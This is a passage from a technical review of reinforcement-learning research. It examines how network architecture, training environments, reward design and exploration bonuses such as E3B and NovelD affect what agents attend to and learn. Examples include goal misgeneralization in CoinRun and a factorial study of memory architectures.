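Bramlage and Cortese (2020), in *Attention or memory?*, give more direct evidence that a network's built-in assumptions matter. They trained agents with PPO on seven Atari games. Instead of pixels, the agents received a list of numbers that included facts such as the ball's coordinates, along with up to 128 irrelevant numbers. They compared a network that used self-attention (the kind of layer found in transformers) with convolutional and fully connected networks of about the same size.

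With a lot of noise, a self-attention network with several heads maintained its performance better than the other two networks. The researchers suspected that the convolutional network had trouble because the relevant numbers were far apart in the list. When they moved these numbers next to each other, the convolutional agents improved, while the self-attention agents stayed about the same. The input contained the same information in both cases, so the convolutional agents must have improved because their network is biased towards combining neighbouring numbers.

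Adding self-attention to a convolutional network had less consistent effects. *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works* (Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2019) trained six such variants with PPO. One added a self-attention layer after the first convolutional layer. It beat the ordinary network in five of ten games, although in two of those the difference was about 1% or less. Another had two self-attention layers and passed on only their output, without the convolutional features that went into them. It did worse than the ordinary network in nine games, including Breakout, where it scored 148 compared with 398.

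Manchin and colleagues also applied the same Grad-CAM-style method to the ordinary network and the variants. In one example, the self-attention agent attended to distant places where enemies could appear, while the ordinary agent attended to little around it. They present this pattern as common but don't measure how often it occurred.

### Networks that have to select

Some networks contain a bottleneck that forces them to select information. The architecture sets the selection mechanism, and the agent learns during training what to select.

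The agent in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* is an early example. A convolutional and recurrent part turns the frame into a grid, with a key vector and a value vector in each cell. A second recurrent network then produces four queries. As in a transformer, the queries and keys determine the attention weights. For each query, the agent receives the weighted sum of the value vectors, which reduces the whole screen to a single vector. Because each cell also has a fixed code for its position, the agent can use a query to find where an object is or what is in a certain place.

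The number of queries, the position codes and the compression into one vector per query stay the same throughout training. The training signal shapes the queries, keys and values, and so shapes what the agent attends to. In most games, the things it attended to included the player, the enemies and the score.

The architecture also computes the queries from the second recurrent network's previous state, not directly from the current frame. The researchers replaced them with fixed queries, which couldn't adapt to what had happened so far, and left the algorithm and rewards unchanged. Performance fell in six of seven games, and the median score dropped from 541% to 275% of the human level. Performance rose in Seaquest, where enemies appear in a regular pattern.

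These attention maps are better evidence of what the agent uses than those of an ordinary transformer, because a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the output. When the researchers pasted an extra fish into Seaquest's frames, at a place where fish never appeared at that time, the agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. However, each cell combines information from surrounding pixels and earlier frames, so a bright cell on the map doesn't identify exactly which pixels the agent used.

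In *One Phase Is Enough* (2026), the reward shapes less of the agent. The robot-control agents use a pretrained image network with frozen weights and a small attention layer that learns which parts of the network's output to pass on. PPO can change which parts the agent uses, but not how the image network represents them. The critic uses data from the simulator, so presumably only the actor's loss trains the attention layer.

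### One weight for each input

Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, tested a much simpler form of selection. Their agents controlled simulated bodies in 12 tasks and received 40 irrelevant variables along with the useful ones. The network multiplied each variable sᵢ by a learned number between 0 and 1:

masked input = σ(φᵢ) · sᵢ

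Here φᵢ is the learned parameter and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Every φᵢ starts at 0, so every variable starts with a weight of 0.5. The architecture keeps each variable's weight the same in every situation, and the reward-based loss determines how large it becomes.

A network without the mask could compute the same outputs, because multiplying an input by 0.1 has the same effect as shrinking all its first-layer weights to a tenth. But if the first layer has 256 units, training has to shrink 256 weights to ignore a variable without the mask, and only has to change one number with it. The mask is therefore purely an inductive bias, since it makes a solution easier to learn without making any new solution possible.

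Adding a mask to the architecture had a large effect. With SAC (soft actor-critic), TD3 (another actor-critic algorithm with a replay buffer) and PPO, masked agents learned faster than unmasked ones and came closer to agents that never received the irrelevant variables. The training signal led the mask to give the irrelevant variables less weight than the useful ones. A mask that could change with each observation did about as well with TD3 and worse with SAC. The same variables were always irrelevant in these tasks, so the extra flexibility had no obvious use.

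Training the mask with either the actor's or the critic's loss worked about equally well, but when both losses trained the same mask, returns fell to nearly zero. Senapati and Hanna attribute this to conflicting gradients and cite Garcin and colleagues' finding that actors and critics learn different representations. But either loss alone produced a useful mask, so the variables that matter are probably much the same for both. The conflict may come more from the size or timing of the two losses' updates.

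### Objects chosen in advance

The selection can also be fixed before the agent starts learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) used an object detector to remove the background from Atari frames. PPO then has to learn which of the remaining objects matter. Strictly speaking, this method changes the network's input, not its architecture.

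In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the opponent instead of the ball. To detect this shortcut, the researchers tested trained agents in games where the opponent stopped moving whenever the ball approached the agent, or was invisible:

| What the agent receives | Normal Pong | Opponent stops | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frames | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
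| Objects as they appear | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Objects as white boxes | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

All the agents achieved the maximum score of 21 in normal Pong, so the reward did little to favor relying on the ball over the opponent's paddle. When two strategies earn the same reward, other factors determine which one the agent learns, and the form of the input seems to have been one of them here.

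Blüml and colleagues credit the combination of object masks and the convolutional network's locality bias, which favours the ball because it touches the agent's paddle. The results fit this explanation, because neither part was enough alone. Agents with full frames had a convolutional network but no masks. The list of properties contained only objects, as the masks did, but it gave a convolutional filter no image in which to find neighbours.

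It's still surprising that the masks made such a difference in Pong, where the background is almost uniform and there is little to remove. Some of the difference may be chance, since each type of input had three training runs.

The masks can also remove useful information. In the normal version of Riverraid, masked agents scored about as well as agents that saw full frames. In a version with a different river, masked agents scored between 2,700 and 2,950, compared with about 6,700 for agents that saw full frames. The masks had removed the river, so the agents could not learn to use it, whatever the reward.

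### Looking back a fixed distance

Transformers can also select among past steps. *Exploring Attention Mechanisms in Transformers for Data-Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (De Dios Allegue, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, studies UniZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of the game. UniZero's transformer can attend to every earlier step in its input and has to learn from data which ones matter.

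The thesis tested two alternatives. Local attention blocks everything outside a fixed window. Gaussian attention starts with a bell-shaped weighting that favors certain past steps, and training can then adjust that weighting. If only the last two of 20 steps matter, a network that initially spreads its attention evenly over all 20 gives those two steps 10% of its attention. Limiting the window to the last four steps raises their share to 50% before any learning.

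In Pong, where a few recent frames show how the ball is moving, the best Gaussian version raised the average score from −14.53 to −6.86 with limited training, so the agent still lost, but by about half as much. The advantage depended on the game and on choosing a suitable window, as expected of a built-in assumption. The architecture determines how far back the agent can look or where it starts looking, and the agent learns through training how to use those steps. That training includes predicting the game's next state, so the reward is only part of the signal.

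### Do different recurrent cells find the same solution?

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared the internal workings of different architectures on a much larger scale in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained four types of recurrent network: a plain one, LSTM, GRU and a simpler gated design called UGRNN. They trained each type with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularization (a penalty on large weights), for a total of 96 combinations. With 30 seeds per combination, this gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks.

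One task was to remember three values, each either +1 or −1, until new ones arrived. The researchers looked for fixed points, which are hidden states that stay the same while the input is constant. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the three values. Unstable fixed points between them directed the network from one memory to another. This arrangement was very similar across all four types of network.

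The types arranged these states differently. One measure related to CKA compares the activity of two networks after the best linear matching. By this measure, networks clustered by type and activation function, and CKA gave similar results. The dynamics also differed in some details. In a task of adding up a noisy signal, the plain network stored the sum along a single direction, while the gated ones spread it over many.

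Part of the similarity comes from the task, because a network that has to hold eight different memories for a long time needs about eight persistent states, whatever its design. The researchers also left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points (under 10% of the networks in the memory task), which made the rest look slightly more alike.

In the adding task, trained networks with ReLU units were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained networks with tanh units, whose output varies smoothly between −1 and 1. A high similarity score between two trained networks may therefore reflect their shared activation function more than anything they learned, which is another reason to measure a baseline.

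All these networks learned from correct answers, not rewards, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Kononov and colleagues found that networks trained with PPO on a similar decision task often kept oscillating, unlike supervised ones. But their study compared training methods, not types of recurrent network. Training the four types with PPO on the same three tasks would show whether they still arrive at the same fixed points when they learn from reward.

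## How much is due to the environment?

What an agent learns to rely on also depends on its environment, even if the architecture, algorithm and reward stay the same. In a game where the coin always lies at the end of the level, an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to find the coin or to run to the end, so the network's inductive bias and chance determine which one it learns. Including a few levels with the coin elsewhere during training can favour finding the coin.

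### Cues that reward can't tell apart

Suppose a simple network predicts reward from two cues that always appear together, a coin and a wall. It multiplies the strength of each cue by a weight and adds the results. The wall is large and has a strength of 2, while the coin has a strength of 1. Both weights start at 0, and the reward is 1. Each update changes a weight in proportion to the error and the cue's strength, so the wall's weight grows twice as fast. Learning stops when the wall's weight is 0.4 and the coin's is 0.2, because the prediction is then 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1, which matches the reward. The network predicts a reward of 0.8 for the wall alone and 0.2 for the coin alone.

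This four-to-one preference comes from how strongly the network responds to each cue, not from the reward. The strength of the response depends on both the image and the architecture. A network that responded more strongly to coins would have learned the opposite preference from the same experience.

If we add some levels in which the wall appears without a coin and there is no reward, the prediction of 0.8 is wrong in those levels. The only weights that predict the reward correctly in every level are then 0 for the wall and 1 for the coin. In this example, even a small share of such levels is enough to correct the weights, but the smaller the share, the longer the correction takes.

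Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize the problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, calling the unintended goal, such as reaching the wall, a proxy goal. A level can't distinguish the two goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only 1% of training levels distinguish the goals. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible return, it may therefore have produced such a policy. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often, because it doesn't account for the network's inductive bias.

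### Buttons that move

Beylier and colleagues looked for this kind of link between two senses. Their PPO agents used images and proprioception (information about the body, such as joint angles) to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles and 5 joints. The agent had four seconds to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour shown on a display.

If the buttons never move, the agent has to look at the display but can find the buttons by proprioception (its sense of its own body position) alone, much as people type without looking at the keyboard. Agents trained with fixed buttons attended more to proprioception than to vision. The researchers then trained agents on a version in which the buttons shifted randomly by 10 cm, so proprioception no longer gave their positions.

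After 50 million steps, the ten agents with moving buttons attended more to the buttons than the ten with fixed buttons (p = 0.009, Cohen's d = −1.31). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It is negative here because the moving-button average, which was higher, was subtracted from the fixed-button average. If attention is normally distributed, a randomly chosen agent from the moving group would attend more to the buttons than one from the fixed group about 82% of the time. The paper calls its test a paired t-test, but the figures match an unpaired test, which is appropriate because the groups contain separate agents.

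Agents with moving buttons also performed far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for those with fixed buttons. They mostly hadn't learned their task, and attention can change with skill. In the fixed version, attention to vision grew as the agents improved, so we would expect low skill alone to reduce attention to the buttons, not increase it. That favours the researchers' explanation, but because the agents with moving buttons scored so poorly, it is unclear whether they used what they saw to press the right button.

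The result also depends somewhat on the saliency method. With gradients, the average difference had the same direction, but the t-test was inconclusive.

Smaller shifts might produce agents that both attend to the buttons and press them reliably. Moving the buttons after training would test the fixed-button agents more directly. If the arm still reached for the old positions, this would confirm Beylier and colleagues' suggestion that the agents had overfitted to body sense.

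### Parking a car

In the car-parking task, attention moved from body sense to vision as the main source of reward changed from reaching the joystick to parking the car. The environment helps to explain why. The gamepad stays in one place, so the agent can find the joystick by body sense, as with the fixed buttons. To park, it has to know where the car is relative to the target, which it can see. The environment therefore determines which sense is useful for the part of the task that the reward makes important. Moving the gamepad during training would help to separate the effects of reward and environment. If attention to vision then rose during the reaching phase as well, the reward for reaching couldn't be what had favoured body sense.

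Beylier and colleagues made a simpler change in Pong, speeding up the ball but not the paddles. The agents then paid much more attention to their own paddle, and eventually attended to it more than to the opponent's. They still learned the game, although it took about 4 million steps instead of 3 million, so poor play is a less likely explanation for the shift than in the button task. However, there were only three agents per setting.

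The environment may also explain why the four algorithms began with similar shifts of attention in the Atari experiments, although those agents shared a network too.

### From 100 levels to 100,000

In CoinRun, researchers can make the environment more varied by adding computer-generated levels. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained convolutional agents with PPO on different numbers of levels, with two runs for each number. They split the activity of a hidden layer into eight features. Two researchers then judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and influenced the predicted value in a sensible way. These are the averages:

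| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

All the agents completed nearly every training level, but they differed greatly in what they had learned. With 100 levels, the predicted value rose smoothly as the agent advanced, which Hilton and colleagues took as a sign that the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects. In a familiar level, the background shows how far away the coin is, so it predicts reward about as well as the obstacles do. Memorising backgrounds becomes much harder with thousands of levels.

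The completion rates are stronger evidence than the ratings. With 100 training levels, individual ratings ranged from 4% to 53%. The raters could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if training is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction, but they call this hypothesis "highly unproven".

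They did show that the main agent used some of these features. When they edited the weights to remove its response to buzzsaws, the agent failed because of a buzzsaw in 12.8% of levels instead of 0.4%, while its other failures hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it failed because of them in 32.2% of levels, so the edited network must still have had other ways to detect them.

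### Moving the coin

Adding levels doesn't help if the same correlation holds in all of them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents with a convolutional network on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

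An agent may run into the coin by accident, so how often it gets the coin can be misleading. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. Langosco and colleagues corrected for such accidents by measuring how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so the visible coin may have had some influence on their behavior.

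They also examined the critic on 950 images and found that it predicted a much higher value near the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. Apparently the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

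Since the actor and critic shared their convolutional layers and experience, the environment alone can't explain this difference. It probably comes from the losses and the separate output layers. The actor only has to prefer "right" in almost every training situation, whereas the critic has to predict how soon the reward will come.

### How much variety is enough?

A small amount of variety in the training levels can change what agents learn to pursue. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins in the rest of it.

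The agents needed more variety in a maze where they had to find cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, they went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that going to the corner first is only a short detour when the cheese is nearby. The agents in Pong may have kept some attention on the unrewarded ball for a similar reason, since they only sometimes lost a point by chasing it.

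An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the two goals aren't perfectly correlated during training. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

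Researchers can also look for useful levels instead of waiting for them to come up by chance. For each level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

If an agent always runs to the corner, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Training on the levels with the highest regret therefore makes these rare, informative levels common. A policy whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum provably stays within that margin of the best possible return on any mix of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random sampling but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. This approach also requires levels that distinguish the goals, and the reward must be correct in those levels.

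### Colour or shape?

In the examples so far, changing where things appear could distinguish between the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line placed randomly in a maze, so only its colour and shape identified the goal. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they took the gem in 89% of 102 cases.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and traced the agents' apparent preference for colour over shape to the colour channels they use to find the goal. An agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. If the agent has learned to find the goal in the green channel, it goes to the yellow gem because a red line is nearly invisible to it. It can clearly see a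 green line, which has the right shape.

The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels. Most of them preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. In a version with a black background, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. The channel an agent used therefore accounted for much of its apparent preference for colour, and chance strongly influenced which channel it used.

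Image quality may have contributed to the original result too. The agents received the mazes as 64 × 64 pixel images, and shrinking the mazes to that size made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed this difference in their own mazes.

### Would another network choose another cue?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, also using PPO and a convolutional network. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then had them choose between pairs of other objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young attribute this to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, but Langosco and colleagues' agents were convolutional too, so that bias can't be the whole explanation. The two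 studies used different networks, objects and image sizes.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training. In the model's simplest form, each feature has a strength, and the arithmetic is the same as for the coin and the wall. If shape has a strength of 2 and colour a strength of 1, an agent trained on a red cross values a blue cross 4/5 as much as its goal and a red ring 1/5 as much. They interpret the full set of strengths as a measure of which objects the network architecture treats as similar. But they fitted the model to agents with only one architecture, so the strengths may reflect how they drew the objects as much as they reflect the network.

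Earlier training environments also mattered. Most of the agents trained on one goal object and then on another. They continued to value features of the first object, and if the two objects shared a feature, they learned less about the second object's new features. Similarly, in the coin example, if the network has already learned that the wall predicts a reward of 1, adding a coin beside the wall produces no error, so the coin's weight stays at 0.

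Brown and Young name other architectures and value-based algorithms such as DQN as important next steps. An experimenter could test whether architecture determines which equally rewarded cue an agent follows by training convolutional and transformer agents with the same algorithm in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze. One run there took about 40 minutes on a graphics card, so 100 seeds for each of the two networks would take about 130 hours if the transformer trained as quickly. The variation between seeds would show how much of the difference in behavior is due to chance. If transformers chose the gem much more often or much less often than convolutional agents did, the difference would come from the architecture, since the reward and the environment would be the same.

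## What happens when architecture and reward are varied together?

Malegaonkar and colleagues ran a factorial experiment, which the CoinRun comparison lacked. They trained six network architectures with and without exploration bonuses, on three tasks and under several versions of the reward, with ten seeds per combination. This took 1,800 training runs and about 16,800 GPU hours, which may explain why such experiments are rare. The same bonus more than tripled the success of some architectures and did almost nothing for others. In the task they analyzed in most detail, success depended mostly on the version of the reward without a bonus, and almost entirely on the architecture with one.

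### Three tasks that require memory

All agents learned with PPO, and within each task every network used the same settings. Every task requires the agent to use information it can no longer observe.

MysteryPath is the invisible-path task mentioned earlier. The agent has 128 steps to reach a visible goal, and a step off the path sends it back to the start. Each episode has a new path, which stays the same until the episode ends, so the agent can use what it learned from each misstep.

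In MemoryS13, an object such as a key or a ball is near the starting point. The agent walks down a corridor to a junction, where it has to pick the matching object. Guessing works half the time. In the main version, the agent sees only a 3 × 3 area, so it has to go and look at the first object before leaving.

TinyReproduce shows the agent ten symbols, each one of four kinds, and the agent has to repeat them in reverse order. The first mistake ends the episode. The agent has nothing to explore, because the symbols appear on a fixed schedule whatever it does. Guessing would succeed about once in a million episodes (1/4¹⁰).

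### Five kinds of memory and one network without any

GRU and LSTM keep the past in a list of numbers. RetNet and GatedDeltaNet keep a table S instead. At each step, the network computes a key k and a value v from its input, and in the simplest case it updates the table by

S ← decay · S + v kᵀ

The network reads the table by multiplying S by a query. Suppose it stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 under the key (0, 1). Ignoring decay, S is then (3, 5), and the query (1, 0) returns 3.

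In RetNet, the table fades at a fixed rate. GatedDeltaNet learns how much to keep at each step, and it can also overwrite stored values. If the key (1, 0) holds 3 and appears again with the value 4, simple addition would store 7, but GatedDeltaNet can replace the 3 with the 4. Mamba-2 also keeps a large state, and the current input determines how fast that state fades. The sixth network has no memory and serves as a control.

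The researchers left out transformers because a transformer's store of past steps grows throughout the episode, which would have required a different training setup. They expect transformers to do best on TinyReproduce, but didn't test this.

### How E3B and NovelD work

E3B, which Henaff, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, pays the agent for observations unlike those it has already had in the same episode. An encoder trained in the same way as ICM's turns each observation into a list of features φ. The bonus is

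b = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ, with C = cI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the earlier observations in the episode and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and the agent has been three times in a place with features (1, 0). C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Returning to the same place pays 1/4, while a place with features (0, 1) pays 1. A place that partly resembles the first, with features (0.6, 0.8), pays 0.36/4 + 0.64 = 0.73. On a grid, the bonus mostly depends on how often the agent has visited a square in that episode.

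NovelD uses the prediction error of RND as a measure of novelty, w. When the agent moves from observation o to o′, the bonus is

b = max(w(o′) − αw(o), 0)

but only if the agent sees o′ for the first time in that episode. As *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) explains, the agent earns the bonus for moving from familiar to less familiar states. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) sets α to 0.5. With that setting, a move from a novelty of 0.4 to one of 0.9 pays 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The reverse move pays nothing, because 0.4 − 0.45 is negative.

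E3B thus gives a bonus at every step, while NovelD gives one only on some first visits. NovelD's bonus also shrinks during training, as RND's does. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) observed this in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* when they combined NovelD's bonus with E3B.

Malegaonkar and colleagues gave the bonus its own encoder, which saw only the current observation. The bonus could therefore change the agent's network only through the reward. This avoids a problem in the CoinRun study, where the curiosity module may have shared an encoder with the policy.

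### One bonus, three outcomes

Researchers often test bonuses on a single network. For example, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same PPO architecture with every bonus. The results below show what such a design can miss. They give average success rates late in training, when the agents earned the game's reward only for success in MysteryPath and MemoryS13, and only at the end of the episode in TinyReproduce:

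| Network | MysteryPath | with E3B | MemoryS13 | with E3B | TinyReproduce | with E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

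In MysteryPath, the five networks with memory performed almost equally without a bonus. Adding the E3B bonus improved GatedDeltaNet by 46 points but GRU by only 4, and NovelD gave much the same pattern. An experiment that varied only the architecture, without a bonus, or only the bonus, with GRU, would therefore have found little effect.

A badly chosen bonus strength probably doesn't explain GRU's small gain. With E3B ten times stronger in preliminary runs, RetNet's success rose from 0.30 to 0.48 while GRU's fell from 0.18 to 0.13. The network without memory did worse with E3B than without it, which makes sense if the bonus sends the agent to new squares and the agent can't remember what it found there.

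In MemoryS13, the E3B bonus helped the networks that had only been guessing. None of the 30 GRU, LSTM and RetNet runs learned the task without a bonus, but all 30 did with E3B. GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 usually learned it without a bonus. E3B still made GatedDeltaNet learn much faster, reaching a steady success rate of 75% after 1.5 million steps instead of 12.6 million.

The researchers say that the E3B bonus equalized the architectures here, but they caution that differences in success rate shrink when every network does well, because the rate can't exceed 1. On a logit scale, which stretches the range near 0 and 1, the networks differed about as much with E3B as without it. The number of runs that learned the task doesn't depend on the scale, so it is a more reliable measure of the bonus's effect.

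In TinyReproduce, no bonus noticeably changed any network's performance. GRU succeeded in about 90% of episodes, which requires roughly 99% accuracy on each of the ten symbols. RetNet scored 0.00 with every bonus, whether the reward came after each symbol or at the end. With a bonus, RetNet had been one of the two best networks in MysteryPath, so the ranking of architectures depends heavily on the task.

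Malegaonkar and colleagues connect RetNet's failure to earlier findings that networks of this type are poor at copying. RetNet failed at both learning rates they tried, but the experiment doesn't show whether RetNet can't hold the sequence or PPO can't train it to do so. Training RetNet on the correct answers would help distinguish these explanations. NovelD was certain to have no effect in this task, because the screen never changes while the agent repeats the symbols, which makes the bonus zero.

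### A small cost for exploring

The reward can also make the architecture irrelevant. In MysteryPath, the penalty of 1/128 point for each step off the path left every network with a success rate of 0.00 when there was no bonus. The agents still chose their actions fairly randomly, but only where they had learned that moving was safe.

Either bonus brought the networks with memory back to roughly the level they had reached without the penalty. E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step, and NovelD's only 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to exceed the penalty to get the agents exploring again.

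The averages don't quite support this, because NovelD rewards few steps. If it rewarded one step in ten, each bonus would be about three times the penalty, and the agent would gain from trying that step. The researchers would have to compare the bonus with the penalty on the steps where the agent risks a fall.

They also report that agents with a bonus first reached the goal after 337 to 9,376 steps. But under their settings, agents collected 8,192 steps before the first weight update, so nearly all of these successes would have come before the bonus could change the agent. The reported step counts may therefore use a different unit.

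A similar penalty in MemoryS13 caused no collapse. The paper attributes this to the lack of a state where the agent can stay without penalty, but its appendix describes an action in that game that carries no penalty. A simpler explanation is that the reward for moving in MemoryS13 outweighs the penalty. An agent that walks to the junction and guesses earns 0.5 on average, and the penalty for even 100 moves would total only 0.12.

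### Does the reward teach the agent what to remember?

Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the effect of a bonus depends on whether the game's reward already teaches the memory that the task requires. How often the agent receives a reward matters less, in their view. They tested this in MysteryPath with two more rewards. The aligned reward pays 0.1 for each step of progress along the path. The distractor reward pays a tiny amount for re-entering squares the agent already knows, which is frequent but useless feedback. These are the average success rates of the five networks with memory:

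| Reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Penalty for leaving the path | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Aligned | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Distractor | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The aligned reward worked better than E3B, and adding E3B to it made the agents perform worse. With the distractor reward, the agents rarely succeeded unless they also received a bonus. This supports the researchers' account, since both rewards came often but only the aligned one worked in place of the bonus.

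However, the two rewards differ in size as well as in what triggers them. Each aligned reward is 128 times as large as each distractor reward. The distractor had to be small, because otherwise an agent could earn more by walking in circles than by reaching the goal. The aligned reward also comes immediately after a correct step, which makes it easier to learn which action was right. The experiment can't separate this easier learning from any effect on memory.

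The aligned reward didn't make the architectures more alike, either. Without a bonus, success under this reward ranged from 0.26 for LSTM to 0.75 for RetNet. In MysteryPath, the architectures differed whenever the training signal, whether from the game or from a bonus, got the agents far enough along the path.

Formally, the researchers call a reward structurally sparse if some automaton can match its expected total for every policy without storing enough information to predict the next observation and reward. MysteryPath's reward is structurally sparse because an automaton can output 1 whenever the agent reaches the visible goal, without storing anything. TinyReproduce's is not, because the automaton must store all ten symbols to check whether an answer is right.

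The next question is whether the immediate reward points to the right action. In MemoryS13, no action at the start earns a reward. In a simplified version with four actions, an agent that follows only the immediate reward would choose among them at random and look at the object a quarter of the time. It would succeed in 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 62.5% of episodes, compared with 100% if it always looked. A bonus for new observations rewards looking immediately. The agent then only has to remember which of two objects it saw, which most networks can do.

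If a reward requires the automaton to store everything relevant and can't be improved by correcting the immediate rewards, then an agent that has this information and follows the immediate reward is provably already optimal. This explains why a bonus didn't help in TinyReproduce when the agents received a reward after each symbol.

The theory explains other results less well. When TinyReproduce gives its reward at the end of the episode, a wrong answer ends the episode and brings the reward immediately, while a right answer brings no reward yet. By the theory's definitions, a bonus has something to correct here, but no bonus helped. To explain this, the researchers need a separate proof that a bonus can't change which policy is best when the observations follow a fixed schedule. They also acknowledge that no theorem predicts that a bonus separates the architectures in MysteryPath but brings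 them together in MemoryS13. With only one task for each pattern, other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

### How much of the variation comes from each factor?

For MysteryPath, the researchers split the variation in success among the architecture, the bonus and the version of the reward. Their measure is omega squared (ω²), an estimate of the share of the total variance that a factor explains:

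ω² = (SS − df · MSᵣ) / (SSₜ + MSᵣ)

SS is the factor's sum of squares (the variation it accounts for), df its degrees of freedom, SSₜ the total sum of squares, and MSᵣ the average variation between runs that differ only in their seed. For architecture this gives (5.732 − 4 × 0.0017)/(20.921 + 0.0017) ≈ 0.274. The appendix also uses a partial version of ω² in a separate table, which removes the other factors' contributions from the denominator, so its values aren't comparable with these:

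| Source of variation | ω² |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.274 |
| Bonus | 0.190 |
| Reward | 0.189 |
| Bonus with reward | 0.156 |
| Architecture with bonus | 0.091 |
| Architecture with reward | 0.042 |
| All three together | 0.025 |

The combined entries are interactions. Architecture explains more of the variation than any other single source. But the bonus and the reward are both part of the training signal, and together with their interaction they explain 53.5%, almost twice as much as architecture. Differences between seeds explain only about 3%.

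These shares depend on which conditions the analysis includes. It covers E3B but not NovelD, and it leaves out the network without memory. If that network is included, architecture accounts for about 40% of the variation and the training signal for about 37%, based on the published averages. Which of the two explains more of the variation therefore depends on whether a network without memory counts as one of the architectures.

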